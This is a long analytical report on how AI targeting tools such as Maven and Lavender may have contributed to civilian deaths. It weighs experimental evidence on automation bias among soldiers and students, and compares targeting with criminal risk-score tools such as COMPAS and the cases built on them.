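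Bloomberg's report of September 2026 gives AI a larger role. Citing officials involved in the unpublished review, it said that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The headline of Erfan's newsletter summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), mentions only AI among these four causes. Erfan writes that the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), a Ukrainian magazine's summary of the same report, identifies the system as Maven.

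The March and September accounts may both be right, because they can refer to different steps. Analysts' mistakes would explain how a school got onto a target list. Overreliance on Maven would explain why nobody removed it, if staff took a site's presence in the system to mean that someone had already verified it. Erfan's summary fits this reading, since the hours of work that the software replaced sound like checking. This would be a case of automation bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

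CNN's account complicates this explanation because its sources describe people ignoring their software's warnings, which is nearly the opposite of trusting it too much. Hurried staff could do both, accepting a system's list of targets while dismissing its warnings that some of the information was old. In that case, haste would explain the mistake better than trust in the system's accuracy.

Without Maven, the outdated entry would still have existed, but the school might not have been hit. If CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, the same forces could have struck only about 100 targets on the first day without Maven, and a naval compound that had never been an intelligence priority might not have been among them. Planners might have reached it days later, or not at all. Maven may therefore have contributed to the deaths by making it possible to attack so many targets so quickly, even if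 it neither nominated the school nor misled anyone about it. Testing this would require the military's records of how it ranked its targets.

### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's influence was more direct in an earlier attack, if Manson's account is correct. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, describes what happened nearby, drawing on Manson's book and on interviews by the American broadcaster NPR.

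Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and the use of part of his left hand. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated but never released the results.

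People already knew about the building at Minab but had recorded it wrongly, whereas by Manson's account they didn't know about the vehicle at Barisha until Maven found it. The commander at Barisha would probably not have attacked at that moment without Maven's detection, although a human observer might have spotted the vehicle a minute later.

Maven's detection was also correct, since there was a vehicle on the road. If Barakat is telling the truth, the fatal mistake was concluding that the people in it were a threat. Shabibi doesn't say whether the software labelled the vehicle as hostile or only as a vehicle. If it only marked a vehicle, a person made the judgment that led to two men's deaths, after the software had drawn attention to them in the middle of a raid. In that case, a measure of the software's accuracy would not count the strike as an error.

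### Somalia before and after December 2017

Single cases can show how a tool might contribute to a death, but not whether it increases deaths overall. Shabibi tried to answer that question for Somalia, where the United States had fought the armed group Al Shabaab with drone strikes and raids for more than a decade.

According to Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia that American special forces used. Airwars has tracked reported American strikes in the country since 2007, and Shabibi compared its records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the results. The deaths per strike and the ratios in the last column are calculated from those results.

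| Airwars' records for Somalia | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike.

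The higher toll per strike is less certain than the rise in the number of strikes. The earlier share, one in seven, is about nine strikes, and the later share, one in five, is about 31. If the risk to civilians from each strike had not changed, a difference this large would still appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time. The records also vary in quality. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars had by then identified 61 events in Somalia in which American action had allegedly harmed civilians. For 31 of them, either the US military had confirmed the event or Airwars had rated the evidence "fair", which requires at least two credible sources. The evidence for the other 30 was weaker.

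A larger difficulty is that much else changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes or the danger to civilians even without AI.

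The timing also suggests that Maven did not start the increase. The United States carried out at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as in the year before, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures in a January 2018 update hosted by Airwars. Maven had been in Somalia for only the last weeks of that year. Some of the strikes under the looser rules therefore fall in Shabibi's "before" period, so comparing the two periods understates the difference between the two policies.

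Maven may still have had an effect. It was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, and attacks increased after its introduction. The looser rules may even have made the software more useful, since a commander who needs less certainty can act on more of its detections. Two years of strikes under the new rules without Maven would help to separate the causes, but in Somalia Maven and the new rules arrived almost together. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that didn't. The Intercept, which published the same investigation, concedes that the lack of official information makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Its headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), gives the order of events correctly, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI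 caused the increase.

The figures do count against the claim that Maven made American strikes safer for civilians. A Palantir spokesperson, asked about the investigation, called the technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". There is no sign of that in Somalia, though the effects of the looser rules could be hiding a benefit. Manson also reports that the first Maven models detected objects with an accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models may have done better there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson writes that the risks of making mistakes there were lower, which can only mean lower for the military.

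### A strike that the military could not trace

Even the American military may be unable to say whether AI helped choose a particular target. On the night of 2 February 2024, its aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

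When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The second answer weakens the first, because an investigation can't find signs of AI if nobody recorded its use or looked for it. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

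Better records seem possible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which Whitworth led, uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If that label stayed with a target from nomination to strike, investigators could at least count the strikes that began with software. To learn whether Maven had changed a decision, they would also need to know what the approver saw and what other evidence the approver had.

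## What experiments show about people who receive machine recommendations

Researchers can rarely tell from military records what an approver would have decided without the software. In experiments they can, because they control what people see and can record their decisions before and after they receive a machine's advice. They look for two opposite mistakes, relying too much on the advice (automation bias) and rejecting it even when it is better than one's own judgment (algorithm aversion). Experiments with simulated military decisions have found both.

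### Advice from a robot that was guessing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave volunteers a simulated drone mission and a robot adviser whose advice was random. The volunteers were 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike.

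In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed with their answer in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, whether or not the answer was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

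When the robot disagreed, the students changed their answer 58% of the time and the online participants 67%. Both groups reversed their decision on whether to fire about as often (62% and 67%). When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their answer. The students' initial answers were right in 72% of rounds, but in the rounds where the robot disagreed, only 54% of their final answers were right. The online group's accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance.

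Some of this deference was reasonable, because people who barely remember a picture have some reason to trust an adviser who may have seen it better. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, and the robot had introduced itself as able to process images of this kind. Among the students, those who changed their minds had been less confident than those who didn't (49 against 66). But the online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, even though it had said it could be wrong and had never shown any skill.

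The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. A plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box changed people's minds 65% of the time, compared with 68% for a talking humanoid. A targeting tool therefore doesn't need a face or voice to change people's minds.

### Advice that people can check

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested people who could often work out the answer for themselves. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds per picture. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and the researchers attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst.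 They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger, drawn from the 9,000 adults in nine countries who did the same experiment in 2022.

In the easier half of the rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible to identify it. In those rounds, the researchers estimate that cadets switched to a wrong answer after about 8% of the AI's wrong recommendations and civilians after about 18%.

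Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, classifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in untimed practice rounds. The civilians classified only 52% correctly, barely better than chance, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart can't recognise bad advice. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores.

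The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. It covers 516 trials for the cadets, roughly the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% = 519). If these are the same trials, the researchers counted cadets who already had the right answer, and so had nothing to change, as having rejected the advice.

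Participants relied on the machine even less in an Australian experiment. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 short video clips in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision about shooting.

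With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, but that can't be the whole explanation, because people followed Holbrook's robot even though it gave a similar warning. The cadets could also see for themselves what the stranger was holding. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the full project report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits its conclusion to fairly simple situations where people trust their own eyes.

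### Officers and serving personnel

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, studied 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Acting as drone pilots, they decided whether to attack a group of enemies after reading about the risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure. They had either 15 or 4 seconds, and received AI advice in only some rounds. After each decision, they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

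The average responsibility rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4 seconds. These differences are statistically significant but small, and participants felt largely responsible in every condition. The type of scenario had the only significant effect reported on how often participants attacked, although the researchers had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI.

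*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about a similar task in which the AI's advice was sometimes obviously wrong, reports that cadets and officers made more wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended such choices. Time pressure did not strengthen this effect. Military training and visible errors therefore don't remove automation bias, even if they reduce it. Participants again felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, though they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong.

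The largest of these studies suggests the opposite. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting tool. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear, especially when an attack was likely to cause high collateral damage.

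This is important evidence against the officers' accounts of Lavender, because the participants came from the same armed forces and the interface resembled one in use. But a person may reject a recommendation because it came from an algorithm or because the attack would kill many civilians. The difference matters because distrust of software might disappear as people get used to it, whereas reluctance to kill civilians is the kind of judgment that human approval is supposed to provide.

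| Study | Participants | Evidence they had besides the advice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students; 423 online adults | Memory of a briefly shown picture | Changed 58% and 67% of answers that the robot disputed |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets; 702 civilians | Visible features of an aircraft | Switched to a wrong answer after 8% and 18% of wrong AI recommendations |
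| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Video of the person | No significant effect of labels |
| Salatino and colleagues | 36 Belgian cadets and officers | Description of the enemies and risks | Felt responsibility fell by 6 points |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Replica of a targeting tool | Aversion, strongest with high collateral damage |

People deferred most when they had the least evidence of their own. The studies differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, but Holbrook's less confident participants did change their minds more often, which supports the pattern. An officer who only confirms that a person on Lavender's list is a man has no evidence about whether he is a fighter, so the officer is in a similar position to Holbrook's participants.

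### Whether people treat a machine differently from a human adviser

Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary trust in colleagues. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI (6.5%) and a human analyst (6.1%). The adviser's reported quality mattered more. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing.

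Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found a similar pattern among people who had worked with their assistant for much longer. For three months, 62 American cadets did command exercises with either a robot assistant or a human one. They then had to choose among five outcomes in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million). After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

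The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. About half ended up with their original choice. No comparison group answered the question three times without advice, so repeated questioning may explain some of the changes. Still, the results suggest that advice can change a choice between lives as well as an answer to a factual question. An approver who correctly identifies every target could still accept a tool's recommendation about how many civilian deaths an attack justifies.

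If recommendations from machines and humans are equally persuasive, an army that replaces an analyst with a tool may not make its approvers more deferential. Mistakes could still have larger consequences, because an error in a model can affect every name it scores rather than one analyst's files. Approvers can also ask an analyst to explain a conclusion, but it is difficult to find out how an opaque tool reached one.

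### Blame and attitudes

Approvers may also expect others to blame them less when a machine advised them. Research on observers gives mixed support for this. Tossell and colleagues cite evidence that people blame humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful failures to act. Salatino and colleagues cite work in which people assigned moral responsibility to machines. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reviews earlier research and reports that studies of how people judge AI decisions have reached inconsistent conclusions.

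Most of this work compares a person with a machine that acts on its own. When an officer approves a tool's mistaken recommendation, observers have to divide the blame among the officer, the software's developers and the commanders who adopted it. Judgments about a robot acting alone don't show whether people would blame the officer fully for having had the final say or partly excuse the officer for being misled by the software.

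*Trust but Verify* (Lushenko, 2024), published by the Modern War Institute, describes an experiment on service members' attitudes to military AI. Paul Lushenko, an American officer and scholar, varied how the AI was used, what it achieved and who oversaw it, then asked service members whether they would work with it. He reports that they generally doubted the merits of working with machines in a hypothetical war against a comparable power. Their trust depended on the technology's specifications, its apparent effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

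Among civilians in the aircraft study, those who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed led by 7 points. Neither survey shows that the public objects less to a tool that advises an officer than to a weapon that selects its own targets, because regulatory oversight is not the same as an officer's approval, and people can have confidence in AI generally without being willing to let it recommend whom to kill.

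### Remedies

Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overreliance. But participants in their own research had already chosen an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first helps mainly when the person has evidence for the decision. It would at least leave a record of what the approver thought before the software influenced them.

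*Black Box Warfare* found that features explaining the tool's output reduced aversion and led personnel to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which overly simple or demanding explanations increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

People did better with more time in two studies outside targeting that Salatino and colleagues summarise. In one, people screening luggage X-rays performed worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9 and accepted many of the software's wrong recommendations. In the other, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds than with 25. *Split-Second Decisions* found no such effect on morally difficult choices. All three studies compare only short intervals, so we can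 learn little from them about how much it would help to give an analyst an hour to investigate a target.

A little knowledge of AI may increase people's reliance on it. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI had an estimated 25% chance of changing their answer after its advice, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A short course that mainly teaches officers what a tool can do might therefore have the same effect. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining training with better design and organisational procedures, partly on the basis of accidents in American air defence.

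More accurate software makes fewer mistakes, but people may catch fewer of those that remain. Kahn and colleagues quote a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a tool is right nine times out of ten, a reviewer who approves everything will usually be right too, and has little incentive to keep checking for errors.

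### From a simulation to a target list

No lives were at stake in these experiments, and most of the participants were students, civilians or cadets who had never approved an attack. In war, the risk to real lives and the possibility of prosecution could make people more careful, but exhaustion, anger, fear or pressure from commanders to produce targets could make them less so. Stress doesn't always increase trust in machines. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

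Commanders can also order officers to accept a tool's list, and an officer who does so may be obeying a superior without having any particular faith in the software. The general approval that Lavender's users described would be an example. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they attribute the tool's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. On either account, an experiment on one person's psychology would miss the commanders' part in the decision.

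The order of events also differs. Holbrook's and Kahn's participants looked at a picture and formed a view before they heard the advice. An officer reviewing a tool's list usually first encounters a person as a suspected fighter. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", and the researchers suggest that people may resist a machine's advice to harm more than its advice to hold back. This resistance may be weaker in approvers who had no chance to see the person as a civilian first.

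The experiments also focus on people who accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the software raised no alert. These errors matter for targeting because a reviewer may take the absence of a warning as a sign that a building is not a school.

Approvers can therefore be independent, but this can't be assumed. It depends on whether they have evidence about the target that didn't come from the tool, the competence to judge that evidence, and permission to say no. Without such evidence, an approver can hesitate or refuse but can't discover that the tool is wrong.

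Armies could measure this directly by adding files that they know to be wrong to a reviewer's queue, removing them before anyone could act on them, and counting how many the reviewer approved. If reviewers approved most of the false files, their signatures on the real ones would be weak evidence that anyone had checked them.

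## What courts and police forces learned from risk scores

American courts and police forces have used software to give people risk scores for more than twenty years, but judges and officers still make the decisions. Many of their records are open to researchers, who have followed the scored people for years and compared decisions made with and without a score. Armies have published nothing comparable about targeting tools, so civilian risk scores are the best-documented case outside the laboratory of people making decisions based on software recommendations.

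### Unequal errors in COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compares scores from Broward County, Florida, with the same defendants' arrests over the next two years. It counts a medium or high score as "higher risk". The first two rows below are calculated from its counts.

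| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People followed for two years | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positives. Among people with no new arrest, the tool had rated Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a published rejoinder, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and not shown that the tool was racially biased. The tool's defenders could point to the last row of the table, where a higher-risk rating means nearly the same thing for both groups.

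Both sides' figures can be right, because the two groups had different rates of new arrest. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, *t* the share of those people whom the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who have a new arrest. Among people with no new arrest, the share whom the tool wrongly flags is then *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*. If *t* and *v* equaled the county's overall values of 62.6% and 61.4% for both Black and white defendants, the tool would still wrongly flag about 42% of the Black defendants with no new arrest and 26% of the white ones.

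The same arithmetic applies to a targeting tool. If fighters are more common in one neighbourhood than another, and the tool is equally reliable in both, a civilian in the first neighbourhood has a higher chance of appearing on the list. An overall error rate, such as the 10% that officers reported for Lavender, doesn't show which civilians are more likely to be listed by mistake.

### A secret score at sentencing

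In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge could use COMPAS risk scores when sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned this among the reasons for refusing probation. Loomis objected that he could not test the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group of people rather than him.

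The court agreed that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Wisconsin's corrections department had warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would get a medium or high violence score even if they had never committed a violent offence. The court still allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and not as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a score must warn them that the method is secret, that the scores rely on group data and may be racially skewed, that no study has validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

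The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge had later said that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. Nobody could check this, and an officer who approved a name on a target list could make the same claim. The justices also knew little about the tool. Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, but had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

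### What judges did when they saw scores

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether scores change sentences across many cases in Virginia, where courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. Sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for those who scored below a cutoff. People just below and just above the cutoff were otherwise much alike, so a difference in their sentences can be attributed to the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

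The scores therefore influenced judges, but judges still followed fewer than half of the recommendations for alternatives to incarceration. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac again found no detectable gain in public safety.

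Judges sometimes departed from the scores because they have long treated youth as grounds for leniency, whereas youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by 4. In the courts that responded most to the scores, however, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences widened, partly because judges used their discretion to treat white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same score.

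A more recent trial tested human review in conditions closer to reviewing a target list. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Utah with the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history that dozens of American jurisdictions still provide to judges. The researchers randomly chose which defendants' scores the judges would see and analysed 9,855 cases. Judges decided bail without a hearing, after logging into a website and reading the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal record they chose to look up.

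The software recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. According to the trial's figures, judges released 20% of these defendants without cash bail when they had not seen the recommendation, and 28% when they had. The score made judges more lenient, but they still demanded bail from most of these defendants.

In Utah, judges were harsher than the risk-scoring software, so we can't assume that an officer will be more cautious than a targeting tool and restrain it. Among defendants whom the software would have released, and whose scores the judges had not seen, police or courts recorded a new offence within two years for 9.8% of those the judges released and 14.0% of those who had to pay bail. The judges may have had good reasons to be harsher, such as something in the police officer's statement that the score left out. But bail itself may have made some people more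 likely to offend, and Imai and colleagues warn that these raw figures can't separate the two explanations.

A main criticism of risk scores is that they predict only what will happen if nobody intervenes. Some people will commit no crime whether or not a judge demands bail, others will offend either way, and bail may make some more dangerous. Bail prevents a crime only when the person would have offended without it. Target lists have the same limitation. Even if a tool correctly identifies a junior fighter, its score doesn't show what killing him would achieve, which a commander has to weigh against the expected civilian deaths.

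### Chicago's list

In 2013, the Chicago police used predictions to draw up a list of 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence, which was meant to help them choose whom to visit. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the list for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Predictions put into practice*. The model was meant to predict who would be killed, and it counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. Police headquarters sent district commanders the names with little guidance. At more than two-thirds of the commanders' progress presentations that the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list.

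Over the next year, 405 people died by homicide in Chicago, and three of them were on the list. People on the list were no less likely to become victims than similar people who were not, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, a result based on only nine arrests. The police told the researchers that after shootings, officers had used this list of potential victims to look for suspects.

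Later versions covered far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018, because the model scored everyone arrested in a four-year period. A gunshot victim with no arrests got no score. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and the model counted arrests that never led to a conviction. Officers also misread the scores. About 16% of the scored people were confirmed gang members, but one commander estimated that 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed all of them were members. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

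Prediction has since improved. According to Saunders and colleagues, the developers claim that 29% of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of almost 644,000 people in Chicago and call its accuracy "strikingly high".

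The value of a prediction also depends on what the police do with it. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* contrasts Chicago's list with focused deterrence, in which police warn the highest-risk people directly and offer them social services. A review of two dozen evaluations found that most such programmes clearly reduced violence. Pasco County, Florida, gave people it designated as prolific offenders a visit and a letter. According to a presentation to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, these people faced little further police action on average, but a newspaper reported cases of harassment. In Britain, the West Midlands police and crime commissioner's *RFSDi IOM Evaluation Report* (2023) found too little evidence to support wider use of a police score for managing offenders.

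Even the 29% figure means that 71% of the top 400 were not involved in gun violence. That error rate may be acceptable when police offer someone a social worker, but it would be indefensible for choosing the target of a missile strike.

### How scores can repeat past attention

Police records reflect where officers looked as well as where crimes happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that two districts each have 500 offenders and that every officer catches five a year. The police send 30 officers to the first district and 10 to the second, and make 150 arrests in the first and 50 in the second. A model trained on these arrests will rate the first district three times as dangerous. If the police then assign officers according to the ratings, they will make the same number of arrests in each district next year, and the prediction will seem correct.

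Feedback can also affect individuals. A National Academies report cites the sociologist Sarah Brayne's example of a police programme that added a point to a person's score each time officers stopped them. Officers had instructions to seek out and stop people on the programme's bulletins, so each stop made another more likely. In Chicago, people on the 2013 list were about 50% more likely than similar people to have at least one recorded police contact over the following year. Checking scores against later arrests, as ProPublica did, won't reveal the problem if the police are quicker to arrest some groups for the same conduct. Whether someone is shot is a better outcome to predict than arrest, since it depends much less on where officers patrol.

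Surveillance of an occupied population can cover almost everyone, as it reportedly did in Gaza, so uneven patrols would matter less than they do in a city's arrest records. The training examples can still create a feedback loop, because they come from intelligence officers, who know most about the families and organisations they have watched longest. If analysts examine the people the tool flags, find connections and add them to the training data, the next version will focus even more on the same groups.

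An army's targeting errors are also harder to discover than a court's. A court may learn that a defendant with a high score was harmless if it releases him, but not if it keeps him in jail, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. An army that kills a man on its list never finds out what he would have done, and if it records him as a dead fighter, the mistake counts as evidence that the tool was right. It is not known whether this happened with Lavender. An army could reduce the danger by checking a sample of names against evidence the tool had not used, and by training the tool only on members of the armed group whose role the army had independently confirmed.

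### What carries over to war

Targeting tools also apply group statistics to individuals, and the results can be much worse because fighters are rare. In Broward County, 45% of the defendants had a new arrest, so even a mediocre score was right about most of the people it flagged. Suppose an army screened the invented territory's 5,000 fighters and 995,000 civilians with a tool only as good as COMPAS at telling people apart. The tool would list about 3,100 fighters and 322,000 civilians. Real targeting tools may do far better, but their task is harder because courts score only people the police have already arrested.

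The objection to secrecy also applies to targeting tools, which are more secret than risk scores. Loomis knew his score, could check 21 answers about his record in the COMPAS report, and called an expert witness to criticise the tool. People on a target list usually don't know the list exists.

The evidence on deference is less clear. Judges often rejected the software's advice, but they had evidence from other sources, and no superior could order them to accept a list. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases and encouraged them to override it. An officer with general permission to accept a list and 20 seconds per name is in a much weaker position to disagree. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who then reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. The researchers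 suggest that a low score may protect a lenient judge from blame. A high score on a target list might likewise protect an officer who approves an attack.

The safeguards of a courtroom mostly do not carry over to targeting. Loomis lost, but he had a hearing and an appeal, and the state's highest court explained its decision in writing. A judge can also change a wrong bail decision, but a mistaken strike on someone's home cannot be undone once it has killed him, and it may kill his family too.

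The objection that risk scores judge people by their group has somewhat less force against targeting tools than against sentencing tools. Criminal punishment is supposed to depend on what a person did, so it seems unfair to sentence someone according to what similar people did. In war, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers for belonging to an armed force, even those who have never fired a shot, so membership is a legitimate question. But unlike a uniform, a score shows only that someone resembles members, and for civilians who join the fighting the question is again their conduct, as in a criminal trial.

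### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats policing and war differently. Since February 2025, it has prohibited the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or assessing their personality. The preamble bases this ban on the presumption of innocence, under which authorities should judge people by their actual behaviour. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, so a score that a court considers alongside such facts would probably remain legal. Similarly, the Israeli military says that analysts may not rely on its tools alone. In both settings, the protection depends on whether the person really examines the other evidence.

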